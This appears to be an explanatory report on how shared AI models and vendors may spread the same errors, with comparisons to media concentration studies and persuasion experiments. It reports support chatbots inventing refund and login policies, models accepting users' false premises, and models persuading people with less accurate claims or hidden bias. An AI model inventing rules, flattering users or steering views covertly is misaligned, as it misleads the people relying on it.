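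If that is right, the design of a school's assistant matters as much as which company supplies it. Estonia's app, which asks questions before it helps, should leave more of the thinking to pupils than an assistant that writes the whole essay. Sourati and colleagues similarly note that books and schools also spread the same ideas to everybody, but each reader had to work through them, whereas a model can supply the finished reasoning. They acknowledge that there is a lack of long-term studies on how reliance on models affects thinking.

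### Whether pupils learn the same mistakes

Similar essays are mostly a problem for teachers and admissions officers. A false belief that a whole year group shares could last much longer, but experiments on style and ideas can't detect it. The nearest evidence in Burtch's study comes from Kaggle, which shows contestants their scores on one part of the test data during a contest, then ranks them on a hidden part at the end. Scores fell more between the two parts in contests where the programs were more similar, which suggests that many contestants had tailored their programs to the same quirks in the visible data. Burtch doesn't claim that the similarity caused the falls.

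A Stanford University review of 1,686 papers on AI in schools found only 52 studies that could test cause and effect, Education Week reported in November 2026. Even a good experiment could miss shared mistakes if it compared only average scores.

Suppose 30 pupils take a ten-question test. Without an assistant, 12 pupils get each question wrong, and their wrong answers vary. The class makes 120 mistakes and scores 60%. Now suppose the pupils have studied with an assistant that is right about nine questions and wrong about the tenth. Five pupils still get each of the nine questions wrong, but on the tenth, 27 pupils give the assistant's wrong answer. The class makes 72 mistakes and scores 76%. The assistant has helped, but nearly the whole class now believes the same false thing. To detect this shared error, researchers would have to record which wrong answer each pupil gave, as Kim and colleagues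 did for models, and compare classes that used the same assistant with classes that used different ones or none.

A shared mistake can be easier to notice than scattered ones. A teacher who sees the same wrong answer on 27 tests will suspect a common cause, and can correct the mistake in one lesson. But the teacher will notice only if they know the right answer from another source. If they mark the tests with the same assistant the pupils used, all 27 answers may be marked correct, because models tend to rate their own mistakes as correct.

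Estonia may be able to look for such mistakes. The University of Tartu is running a large randomised trial of the app with Stanford University and OpenAI. The trial combines pupils' chat logs with standardised tests, so researchers could in principle trace a wrong test answer back to a conversation with the app. Its stated aims are to measure learning, motivation, persistence and study habits. The first findings are due by the end of 2026.

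## Customer service: one vendor behind many companies

A customer asking about a refund gets whichever assistant the company has installed, and two competing companies may have bought theirs from the same vendor. Whether their customers get the same wrong answers depends on which part of the assistant causes the mistake.

### How a company builds a support assistant

A support assistant usually has three layers. The lowest is a foundation model from a developer such as OpenAI. A vendor such as Zendesk, Salesforce or Fin builds a platform around the model, and each client company adds its own documents and instructions.

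Suppose a customer asks a shoe shop whether it accepts returns after 40 days. The platform searches the shop's help pages and sends the best matches, along with the shop's instructions, to the model, which writes the reply. Zendesk's search can also use customer forums and outside websites that the company has approved, according to Zendesk's *How does AI generative search choose which article to pull information from?* Companies can also write procedures in ordinary language. The assistant uses these to plan its steps and shows the company a preview before it goes live, according to OpenAI's account of Zendesk's system.

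| Layer | Who controls it | Failures that several companies can share |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | The developer | False or outdated general knowledge, a tendency to guess, outages |
| Platform | The vendor | Faulty searches, bad updates, outages, stolen data |
| Documents and instructions | The client company | None, unless companies copy the same text |

If a shop's help page gives the wrong returns period, only that shop's customers are misled, but the error may reach them in more than one way. An older list of Zendesk's AI features has 16 entries, all of which use OpenAI's models. Several are for human staff, including one that drafts replies from the shop's help pages. A customer who doubts the chatbot and asks for a person may therefore get much the same answer.

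A vendor can also change many companies' answers at once. In March 2026 Intercom, now called Fin, said it had moved nearly all English chat and email conversations from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0 to its own model, Apex (*Announcing Fin Apex*, 2026). The share of customers' issues resolved by one large gaming company's assistant rose from 68% to 75% overnight. A new fault could have spread just as fast. Other developers can now build on Apex too (The Letter Two, *Intercom Turns Fin Into a Developer Platform*, 2026). Because Fin hasn't named the open-weight model Apex is built on, they can't tell whether a rival's assistant started from the same one.

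### Invented policies

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said that people who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's policy, stated on a page the chatbot linked to, excluded requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the discount, but the airline refused.

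Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, which awarded C$650.88 in damages (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information its chatbot gave, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

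The case is weak evidence about language models. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's launch, and Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked. The chatbot may have given every customer the same scripted reply.

A later case certainly involved an AI bot. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, found that switching devices logged them out. Goldman's *A customer support AI went rogue* (2025) reports that a support email signed "Sam" told them this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. There was no such policy, and Sam was a bot. Some users reported cancelling their subscriptions before a co-founder, Michael Truell, corrected the claim on Reddit. The logouts seem to have come from a bug that appeared on slow connections, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*. Cursor refunded the developer who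 had raised the issue and began labelling AI-written replies.

Both errors concerned one company's rules, so other companies' assistants had no reason to repeat them, and someone at the company knew the truth. But companies that use the same model can share its tendency to make up a plausible rule when their documents don't contain one. If their documents leave out the same thing, their assistants might invent similar rules, since models tend to favour the most typical answer. This is a conjecture, because neither case involved more than one company.

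### When every assistant stops at once

In a common-mode failure, several systems fail at the same time because they share a component. Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 9 June 2025, a routine update cut many of OpenAI's servers off from their network. At the worst point, about 35% of ChatGPT requests and about 25% of requests from other companies' software failed. OpenAI took more than 15 hours to restore everything.

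The effect on support platforms depended on whether they had a backup. Zendesk (2025) reported errors and delays over 33 hours, during which its engineers could only wait for OpenAI. That figure probably overstates the disruption, because OpenAI's service for other companies had fully recovered about 21 hours before Zendesk's end time. Kustomer listed its AI agents and its tools for human staff as affected for about eight and a half hours, according to Pingoru's *Kustomer incident* (2025). Kore.ai told clients that it had no control over the problem and suggested they switch models, according to IsDown's *OpenAI downtime being observed* (2025). Fin was slow or gave errors for only 18 minutes before it switched to another provider, according to Intercom's *Fin AI Agent degraded performance* (2025).

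Intercom moved traffic for Fin, its customer service agent, from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's, as the Intercom engineer Ketan Bhatt explains in *Running a Reliable Service over Unreliable Parts* (2025). Switching requires spare capacity, which Bhatt says is hard to get. Intercom keeps enough for two to three times Fin's normal traffic. If all of OpenAI's business customers tried to switch at once, the other developers might not be able to serve them.

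If at least 40% of its requests to OpenAI fail within a minute, Salesforce's Agentforce platform sends all requests to a backup, the same model on Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Salesforce's *When LLMs Go Down, Ensure Your Agents Stay Up*. This keeps the assistants running but doesn't make their answers more independent.

Azure can also fail, and in June 2026 a fault there slowed another vendor's assistants, according to boost.ai's *Performance degradation of Azure OpenAI models* (2026). Later that month, a problem at OpenAI disrupted Zendesk's AI agents for about 40 minutes, even though Zendesk had by then added other model suppliers, according to its *Service Incident June 19 2026* (2026). On 13 November 2026, a fault at Anthropic disrupted both Claude and the service that other companies use to build on it, as McNeal reported in *Anthropic’s Claude is experiencing a widespread outage,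 causing elevated errors* (2026).

An outage leaves customers without an answer rather than with a false one, but it can cut off two sources of help at once. During the June 2025 outage, a customer who gave up on a shop's assistant and tried ChatGPT could have got an error there too.

### A theft from a shared vendor

Drift is an AI chat agent for sales enquiries, made by the software company Salesloft. The Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that between 8 and 18 August 2025, thieves used stolen access tokens, which let one program access another, to copy large amounts of data from the Salesforce accounts of companies that used Drift. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, according to CyberScoop.

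Salesforce and Salesloft cancelled Drift's tokens and removed Drift from Salesforce's app marketplace, and Google disabled Drift's connection to company mailboxes, according to Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift tokens enable data theft across integrations*. Drift's clients also had to replace the keys to every other program they had connected to it. Some affected companies believe the thieves wanted customers' contact details and support records for later attacks, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*.

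The weak point was the vendor's platform, so using a wider variety of foundation models would not have prevented the theft. The theft exposed companies' records but, as far as these accounts show, did not change what any chatbot told customers. It could affect what people believe only indirectly, for example if a criminal uses a stolen support record to pose as the company.

### A savings question with a planted mistake

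The consumer organisation Which? came closer to testing for shared errors. In September 2025 it put 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Meta AI and the search engine Perplexity, and it published the results in November. An Overview appeared for only 28 of the questions, so there were 228 answers. Experts, including staff from Which?'s money and legal helplines, marked the answers for accuracy, usefulness and other qualities. Perplexity scored highest, with 71 out of 100, and Meta AI lowest, with 55.

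These were general assistants, not companies' support bots, but they use models from some of the same developers, and customers often ask them the same questions. Laughlin, in *Can you trust AI?*, describes several mistakes that more than one assistant made:

| Question | Mistake | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| How to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance | Didn't notice that the allowance is £20,000 | ChatGPT, Copilot |
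| Rights when broadband is too slow | Overlooked that only some providers have signed up to a voluntary code | ChatGPT, AI Overviews, Meta AI |
| How to claim a tax refund | Linked to expensive refund firms alongside the free official service | ChatGPT, Perplexity |
| Compensation for a delayed or cancelled flight | Suggested that the airline must be at fault | All the assistants |

An ISA is a British tax-free savings account, and Which? had deliberately put the wrong allowance in the question. ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules, while Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure. Someone who asked two of these five assistants at random would have had a one-in-ten chance of picking the two that missed the mistake. They would have had a six-in-ten chance of getting one corrected and one uncorrected answer, and the disagreement could have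 alerted them to a problem.

ChatGPT and Copilot both use OpenAI's models, but this result does not show that the shared model caused both to miss the mistake. If two of the five assistants had missed it at random, there was a one in ten chance that they would be this pair. Which? asked each assistant each question only once, and the same assistant might have noticed the mistake on another try. Which? also included a deliberate mistake or garbled wording in each of the four subject areas, but described only this result in detail. The models may also have had the right figure for the allowance but gone along with the user's number, as chatbots went along with a false premise when NewsGuard asked why Zelensky had banned Truth Social. Asking directly how large the allowance is, many times, would separate these explanations.

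Products that use the same model don't always make the same mistakes. Google uses Gemini to write answers for both AI Overviews and Gemini, but AI Overviews got the broadband question wrong and Gemini got it right.

The flight question is the most worrying, because assistants from several companies made the same mistake. Under the UK rules, an airline that blames extraordinary circumstances has to prove them, and it may still owe compensation if it could reasonably have got the passenger there on time. Laughlin recommends trying two or three assistants, but on this point they would all have agreed. Copilot also wrongly said passengers are always entitled to a full refund, and Meta AI gave the wrong amounts and times. A passenger who compared the answers might have noticed the different amounts, but not the mistake about fault. The test can't show whether the models learned the mistake about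 fault from the same web pages or whether it is a common misunderstanding that a human adviser might share.

Outdated knowledge probably led assistants from three companies to name the wrong Pope, and it can affect advice about money too. According to Which?'s *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?*, ChatGPT was still giving the UK's deposit guarantee limit as £85,000 in 2026, months after it had risen to £120,000. A bank's support assistant should give the right figure if the bank has updated its own documents.

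### Wrong advice about rights

Most customer-service errors pose little risk to public knowledge because they concern one company's fares, fees or settings, which the customer can check against a contract, a web page or the next bill.

Unlike a company's own policies, the law on customers' rights applies to every company in a market. A passenger who asks two airlines' assistants about compensation might get the same misreading of the law from both and take it as confirmation. An airline's own documents would prevent this only if they explained the law correctly. The passenger also has little reason to look further, since the answer seems to come from a company that ought to know.

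Companies also have less reason to notice mistakes in their own favour. Air Canada learned of its chatbot's error because a customer, Moffatt, claimed money that the chatbot had promised. If the chatbot had said there was no bereavement discount, Moffatt might have paid the full fare and never complained. The tribunal's ruling makes companies answer for false information, but only when a customer discovers it and brings a claim.

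Companies gave customers wrong advice about their rights before AI, and call-centre staff reading from a script can repeat a company's misreading of the law just as consistently. A shared platform could help, because a vendor could give all its clients' assistants the regulator's text. Which? tested too few questions to show how often assistants get rights wrong, and it didn't test companies' own support bots. A more direct test would be to ask the support assistants of many airlines, shops and banks the same legal questions and have lawyers mark the answers. Comparing the answers only with one another would miss any mistake that all the assistants make.

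## What concentrated ownership did to television and print news

Many US local television stations depend on a few owners, much as many customer service operations depend on a few AI suppliers. *Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues, 2024) reports that Nexstar, Sinclair and Gray own 40% of the stations that produce local news. These companies bought stations at different times in different places, so researchers can compare a station with its rivals before and after a sale. Such comparisons are stronger evidence of cause and effect than most of the evidence on AI models.

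### What changed when Sinclair bought a station

On 1 September 2017, Sinclair bought the stations of Bonten Media Group, a smaller company. Ten of them, in seven markets, produced their own news. In *Local News and National Politics*, Martin and McCrain (2019) collected transcripts of weekday local news from 743 stations from June to December 2017. They split the transcripts into 7.4 million 2.5-minute segments and used software to estimate how much of each segment was about national or local politics.

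They then compared changes at the purchased stations with changes at rival stations in the same markets. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that happened to all of a market's stations at once. After the sale, coverage of national politics fell by about 1.3 percentage points at the rivals, perhaps because of that autumn's hurricanes, and rose by about 1.7 points at the purchased stations. The effect of the sale is the difference between these changes, about 3 points. That is a quarter more national politics than the average station showed, or nearly a minute in a half-hour programme. Coverage of local politics fell by about 1.5 points.

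Martin and McCrain measured political slant by comparing the phrases in national politics segments with those that Republicans and Democrats use in Congress. The purchased stations moved to the right by about one standard deviation, enough to take a station from the middle of the range to further right than roughly five in six stations. The shift was small compared with the range in Congress, because local stations differ from one another much less than politicians do.

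Cost is part of the explanation. Sinclair can run a segment from one central studio on every station it owns, but a report on a town council is useful to only one. Sinclair also requires its stations to show certain central segments, many of them conservative commentary. But the stations it bought increased their coverage of foreign policy and of scandals involving President Trump by similar amounts, and a purely partisan owner would have had reason to avoid the scandals. The stations did not show more crime stories, which need local reporters.

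The purchased stations lost few viewers, about 600 households per programme, or 2.5% of a typical audience, and this drop could be chance. Stations that Sinclair had owned for longer had about 7,000 fewer households watching than their local rivals. Audiences may therefore leave slowly, or these stations may have been less popular to begin with. Martin and McCrain point out that people also watch local news for the weather, sport and crime, so a change in political coverage gives them only a weak reason to switch.

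Sinclair may not be typical. Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues followed 216 station purchases by Sinclair, Nexstar and Gray. Sinclair's stations cut their coverage of local places and politicians by about 10%, but Nexstar's increased theirs by a similar amount, and Gray's showed no significant change. Common ownership let one company change many stations, but the direction of the change depended on the company.

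Martin and colleagues also found no detectable effect on how much people knew about their members of Congress. Television coverage does matter, since people know more about their representative where local stations cover that person more. But a sale changes only one of several stations in a market, which is probably why the study found no effect. US rules generally stop a company from owning more than one of the top four stations. Most of the people surveyed were watching something else, so any loss of knowledge among the purchased station's viewers would have been hard to detect.

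### Fox News and votes

The best evidence that slanted coverage changes what people do comes from Fox News, a cable channel that began in October 1996 and is well to the right of the main US television news programmes. By 2000, a fifth of American towns with cable could watch it. Neighbouring towns often differed in access only because their cable companies had made deals with Fox at different times. DellaVigna and Kaplan used these differences to compare voting in 9,256 towns in *The Fox News Effect* (2007).

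Between the presidential elections of 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in towns without it. The two groups had not diverged this way in elections before the channel existed. The effect came to about 200,000 votes nationally, probably enough to decide the close 2000 election.

The effect was larger among people who watched. Fox News persuaded 3% to 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican, counting anyone who watched in a given week as a viewer, or 11% to 28%, counting only those who watched for at least half an hour. The effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels, which suggests that alternatives weaken a slanted source's influence. The effect had not faded by 2004, although viewers had had years to notice the slant and allow for it.

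The original estimate was probably too high. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) found that nearly 40% of the places DellaVigna and Kaplan had counted as lacking Fox News did have it. With better data, the same method gives 0.26 to 0.36 points.

Martin and Yurukoglu also used a different method, based on channel numbers. People watch a channel more if it has a low number, and Fox News's number in a town depended largely on which slots were free when the cable company added it. Where a lower number led people to watch for an extra two and a half minutes a week, the Republican share among those people rose by 0.3 points. They then built a model in which people choose channels that suit their views and their views shift towards what they watch. They used it to estimate that, without Fox News, the Republican share would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 lower in 2004 and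 6.34 lower in 2008. The effect grew because the channel gained viewers and moved further right. The later figures rely more on the model's assumptions, because by then few towns without Fox News were left for comparison.

These studies show that a slanted source can persuade people, but they provide less evidence about concentration. The arrival of Fox News increased the number of channels available to viewers. The closest evidence on concentration is a simulation by Martin and Yurukoglu, in which cable news had substantially more potential influence on elections when fewer companies owned the channels.

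### Entertainment television in Italy

A television network can affect politics without broadcasting any political message. Silvio Berlusconi's private network, Mediaset, reached different parts of Italy at different times in the early 1980s, and at first it showed only entertainment. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019) found in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* that Berlusconi's party did better among people who had been able to watch the network early when he first stood for election in 1994. The difference lasted for five elections and came mainly from the heaviest viewers, who were the very young and the elderly.

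Durante and colleagues also found that people who had watched Mediaset as children were less cognitively sophisticated and less civic-minded as adults, and argue that this made these viewers more open to Berlusconi's populism. Angelucci and De Sio (2023) reply in *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV* that the legacy was more cultural than political. On either reading, fact-checking Mediaset's programmes would have missed the effect, as would a study that ended after a year or two.

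### Copying without a common owner

News outlets can carry the same content even when they have different owners. In *The Production of Information in an Online World*, Cagé, Hervé and Viaud collected everything French news media published online in 2013, including newspapers, broadcasters, web-only outlets and a news agency. They used software to group the articles by event and find which outlet published each story first. Other outlets reproduced a quarter of the stories in less than four minutes. Only about a third of the content was original, and outlets hardly ever named the source they had copied.

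Readers favoured the originals. The 2017 version of *The Production of Information in an Online World* estimates that original content made up 57.8% of what people read, which leaves about two fifths as copied text. Cagé and colleagues measured copied words, not copied mistakes, and copying a correct report does no harm. But a site that copies a report within four minutes has little time to check it, and a reader who finds the same claim on three sites with three owners may take it as three confirmations. An assistant that links to all three sites would give the same false impression.

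### Owners or readers

Readers may influence a newspaper's politics more than its owner does. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, measured the slant of more than 400 US daily newspapers by comparing their language with that of Republicans and Democrats in Congress. People preferred papers that shared their views, and these preferences explained about 20% of the variation in slant, far more than the owner's identity did. This suggests that if one company owns papers in a left-wing town and a right-wing town, each paper will mostly suit its own readers.

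Sinclair's stations moved to the right without gaining viewers, a shift that audience demand does not easily explain. Martin and Yurukoglu likewise calculate that Fox News would have attracted more viewers with a much more centrist slant. The newspaper and television studies may disagree because the two media differ, or because comparing many papers reveals less about owners than following one outlet through a sale. Owners can also change what a newspaper covers without changing its slant. In *Changes in the News Industry and its Impact on Local News Production*, Ewing (2025) found that papers bought by investment firms published less about local politics and more about national politics and sport, and that local people became less informed.

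### Attention instead of revenue

An owner's influence also depends on how many other sources the audience follows, which ordinary measures of concentration ignore. A person who follows only one station is as dependent on it as if there were no others. A 2015 draft of *Media Power*, by the Columbia University economist Andrea Prat, cites 2009 figures that put the Herfindahl-Hirschman index at 545 for US radio, 253 for television stations and 191 for daily newspapers. These scores are equivalent to about 18, 40 and 52 equal suppliers, so none of the three markets looks concentrated by this measure.

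*Media Power* (Prat, 2018) defines a media organisation's power as its ability to make people vote differently from how they would if reporting were unbiased. The measure starts by dividing each person's attention equally among the sources they follow, so someone who follows four sources gives each a quarter. A source's attention share is the average of these fractions over the whole population, counting people who don't use it as zero.

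Suppose candidate B would win a share s of the vote if all reporting were unbiased. An owner with an attention share of a supports candidate A and, in the worst case, wins over that share of B's voters. B is left with (1 − a)s. The owner can force a tie if this equals one half, which means that s is 1/(2(1 − a)). B's lead would otherwise have been 2s − 1, which works out as

a / (1 − a)

The power index is the largest election lead that a media owner could wipe out. An owner with 20% of attention has an index of 25%, enough to turn a candidate's 62.5% to 37.5% defeat into a tie. The index reaches its maximum of 100% when an owner has half of all attention.

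This example applies the same idea to AI assistants. In a town of 1,000 people, every news source charges the same subscription. Assistant X has 300 users, who subscribe to no other source. The other 700 people each subscribe to six sources, and 300 of those 700 include assistant Y. The town pays for 4,500 subscriptions in total.

| | Assistant X | Assistant Y |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 300 | 300 |
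| Share of revenue | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Other sources each user follows | None | 5 |
| Attention share | 30% | 5% |
| Power index | 43% | 5% |

X and Y earn the same, but X could wipe out a lead about eight times as large. Real populations have this kind of imbalance. In *Where do people get their news?*, Kennedy and Prat (2019) used a survey of more than 72,000 people in 36 countries and found that a high-income man with a graduate degree follows about twice as many sources as a low-income woman without a degree. An assistant that people use instead of other sources would therefore gain the most power among those who already follow the fewest.

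Kennedy and Prat treat outlets with the same owner as one source. A measure for AI would also have to combine products that run on the same model, whoever owns them. Suppose two of the other five sources that Y's users follow run on Y's model. The model then has half of those users' attention, or 15% of the town's, and its index rises from 5% to 18%. The higher figure overstates the model's influence, because products with the same model can use different documents and instructions, but counting only by owner would miss the shared model.

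The index measures potential influence and assumes that people believe what they read and never switch sources. In its simplest version, News Corp, the owner of Fox News and *The Wall Street Journal*, could have overturned a 22-point lead in 2012. When Prat adjusted the index to match DellaVigna and Kaplan's results, about 91% of voters counted as immune, and News Corp had a 9% chance of swinging a presidential election. Likewise, if only a quarter of the people in the town believe what they read, X's index falls from 43% to about 8%.

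### How far the comparison with AI models holds

A foundation model saves money as Sinclair's central studio does, by letting one producer supply many outlets. The audience may not notice in either case, because a local station can keep its name when it changes hands, and a shop's chatbot carries the shop's name whichever model it runs on. Sharing is often harder to detect with AI, since television station ownership is public record, while companies don't always disclose which model wrote an answer. The French copying is more like separate developers training on the same web pages, because neither can be detected by counting owners.

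Users may be slow to leave an assistant for the same reason Sinclair's viewers stayed. Someone who uses an assistant mainly to write emails has little reason to switch over its occasional errors about history, and may never notice them.

One large difference from AI models is that a media owner with a political aim can push many stories in the same direction, so that small shifts add up. Most model errors, such as a wrong date for a museum's opening, serve no political aim. Developers also have good reason to correct unintended errors, whereas an owner may want to keep a slant. But models can lean consistently in one direction without anyone intending it, as the chatbots did when they favoured existing climate policies over identical new ones. Developers can also change a model on purpose, as xAI did when it changed Grok's instructions.

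Governments can put pressure on developers too. Prat's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, explains why this is easier when there are few owners. A politician who wants to suppress a story has to compensate every outlet for the scoop it gives up, so the cost rises with the number of independent outlets. In Peru, records kept by President Alberto Fujimori's security chief show payments to most of the country's television networks and newspapers for favourable coverage. A government that wanted to influence AI assistants' answers would need the cooperation of only a few developers, though it would also have to keep many employees and outside researchers from noticing.

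A broadcaster sends the same words to everyone, whereas an assistant answers each person separately, which can make its answers less uniform. If developers respond to demand as newspapers do, an assistant may adapt to each user's views, which would divide people instead of giving them the same belief. Separate answers are also harder to check. Martin and McCrain could search the transcripts of 743 stations, but outsiders cannot read most people's conversations with chatbots.

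The measured effects of television on voting were mostly modest at first and took years to grow. This is only partly reassuring about AI, because the effect of a slanted channel on votes may understate how easily a wrong fact spreads. Many voters have long-standing loyalties that make them hard to sway, but a passenger who asks about compensation for a cancelled flight may have no opinion and simply accept the answer. The next section covers experiments that test the influence of chatbots more directly.

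The finding most likely to apply to AI is that having alternatives limits the harm. Fox News had less effect in towns with more channels, and Sinclair's purchases had no detectable effect on public knowledge where most people watched other stations. But those stations had different owners and newsrooms. A second AI assistant offers less protection because, on multiple-choice tests, when one assistant is wrong, another gives the same wrong answer about a third of the time.

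## Whether people who use the same models come to think alike

Assistants that give similar answers will make people think alike only if people ask them, believe them and treat their agreement as extra evidence. Researchers have tested each of these steps, mostly in short experiments. It is harder to tell whether the beliefs of a whole population become more similar over years. Assistants that flatter their users may instead push them further apart.

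### How many people ask

Ten per cent of people get news from AI chatbots each week, up from 7% in 2025, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), based on a survey in dozens of countries. The share is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Use did not rise in the United Kingdom or the United States, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* (2026). Only 1% of people call AI their main source of news, and the heaviest news consumers are the most likely to use it, so most users still have other sources to compare it with.

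A Reuters Institute survey found that 44% of chatbot users trust the news chatbots provide, compared with 17% of non-users. A third of users also ask a chatbot whether a news source is reliable, which gives the model some influence over what they believe from other sources. In the 27 countries where the survey asked about links, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the original source, so fewer than half of those users say they click through regularly.

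News is a small part of what people ask AI assistants about. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at a billion and list money, health, work and legal problems among the subjects people raise with assistants. People have no settled opinion on many of these subjects.

### Whether a conversation changes minds

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models argue with nearly 77,000 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation of about nine minutes with a model told to defend a particular position. On average, a conversation moved opinion 9.4 points towards that position, compared with people who had no such conversation. Talking to GPT-4o moved people about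 ten points, while a 200-word message by the same model moved them about seven. A month later, roughly four of the ten points remained.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked better than telling it to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values. The researchers checked the claims with a model, whose ratings they compared with those of professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81% of all the claims as accurate. But the most persuasive models became less accurate when they used more facts. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. Making false claims doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive, because a model that the researchers told to make up information was no more persuasive than before. The number of claims seems to have mattered, whether or not they were true.

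*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI with skilled human persuaders. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose their issues and did about eight hours of paid research, but the models moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made a model write as briefly and slowly as a person. Among people who had opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

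These experiments show how persuasive a model can be when it is told to persuade people who have agreed to talk to it. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction, and a person at home can end the conversation. The models would also have to push everybody the same way for opinions to converge. If they did, people would probably move closer together. In the 2025 experiments, people who initially disagreed with a position moved 15.2 points towards it, compared with an average of 9.4, although people who already agree have less room to move.

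Advisers without a fixed position seem to influence people less. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but neither changed what participants did when money was at stake. When advisers suggested an amount of money, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90. The human advisers resembled the people they advised because both came from the same population. The AI came to resemble its users by adapting to each one's view, which left it with little new to offer.

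People may also persuade more cautiously than models do. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that human persuaders were least persuasive when they argued for false claims they didn't believe. A speaker's doubts therefore give listeners some protection.

### Opinions that arrive while people write

An assistant can also influence people without arguing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and the others had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant favour one side. Judges who read the posts found that the assistant's opinion had affected what people wrote. It also shifted the views people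 reported in a survey.

People who wrote with a biased AI assistant were twice as likely as others to agree with its view in their writing, and most didn't notice the bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). The result held for a second topic. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which reports two later experiments with 2,582 people, again found that attitudes moved towards the assistant's position.

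The experiments on Indian and American writers showed that suggestions make texts more alike, but here the writers' stated opinions changed too. Jakesch and colleagues point out that a model may favour a view by accident, so nobody has to intend this effect. But they deliberately used a strongly biased model and a topic on which they expected few people to have entrenched views, so an ordinary assistant with a slight lean probably has a smaller effect.

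### Counting one source several times

A person who hears the same claim from three assistants should ask whether the three answers rest on separate evidence, but experiments on correlation neglect show that many people don't.

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid people, mostly students in Bonn, to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an estimate that was right on average but contained random error. One group saw the four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and then, in place of each of the other three, the average of that estimate and A's. One round looked like this:

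| Computer | Its own estimate | What the second group saw |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 |
| B | 9 | 10.5 |
| C | 10 | 11 |
| D | 0 | 6 |
| Average | 7.75 | 9.875 |

Both groups had the same information, because people in the second group could work out the original estimates. For example, doubling 10.5 and subtracting A's 12 gives B's estimate of 9. Someone who averages the four numbers on the screen gives A's estimate 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%. The true number in this round was 10, and the median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. Double-counting happened to help here, but over many rounds it pulls people's estimates too far towards A's. The two groups' answers differed significantly in nine rounds out of ten, always in the direction that double-counting would produce.

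Tripling the payment didn't reduce the error. Most people in the second group either corrected for the overlap almost completely or ignored it. The error nearly disappeared with only two computers, and most people also got the answer right after seeing both versions of the task. So they could do the arithmetic, but many didn't notice that they needed to. Enke and Zimmermann had explained exactly how the numbers were produced and tested everyone's understanding. People who compare two assistants get no such explanation, and often can't find out which models the products use.

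*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) used invented news articles instead of numbers. Participants read four articles on one side of a question and one on the other, then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with the majority's claim. In some groups the four articles cited four different experts, and in others they all cited the same one. A baseline group instead read one article on each side. The table shows how much higher the other groups' ratings were than the baseline group's.

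| Subject | Four articles, four sources | Four articles, one source |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's economy will keep improving | +15 | +13 |
| Sweden should approve a tax policy | +12 | +11 |
| There was a bear at a local school | +23 | +4 |

On the questions about Japan's economy and the tax, one expert cited four times was about as convincing as four experts. Participants could usually pick out the names they had read, so they hadn't overlooked the repetition. Repetition was less convincing on the question about the bear, perhaps because everybody understands that four reporters repeating one witness's story doesn't add witnesses. Questions about medicine, law or the economy are more like the question about Japan.

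This result calls for some caution. Four journalists might all quote one expert because she is the best, and then the repetition does carry some information. FORRT's *The Illusion of Consensus*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, a student project, and records it as a failure. Later experiments suggest that people give separate sources more weight when it is clear that they are separate. Clear labels could therefore reduce correlation neglect, which is a common mistake, but assistants' answers rarely include them.

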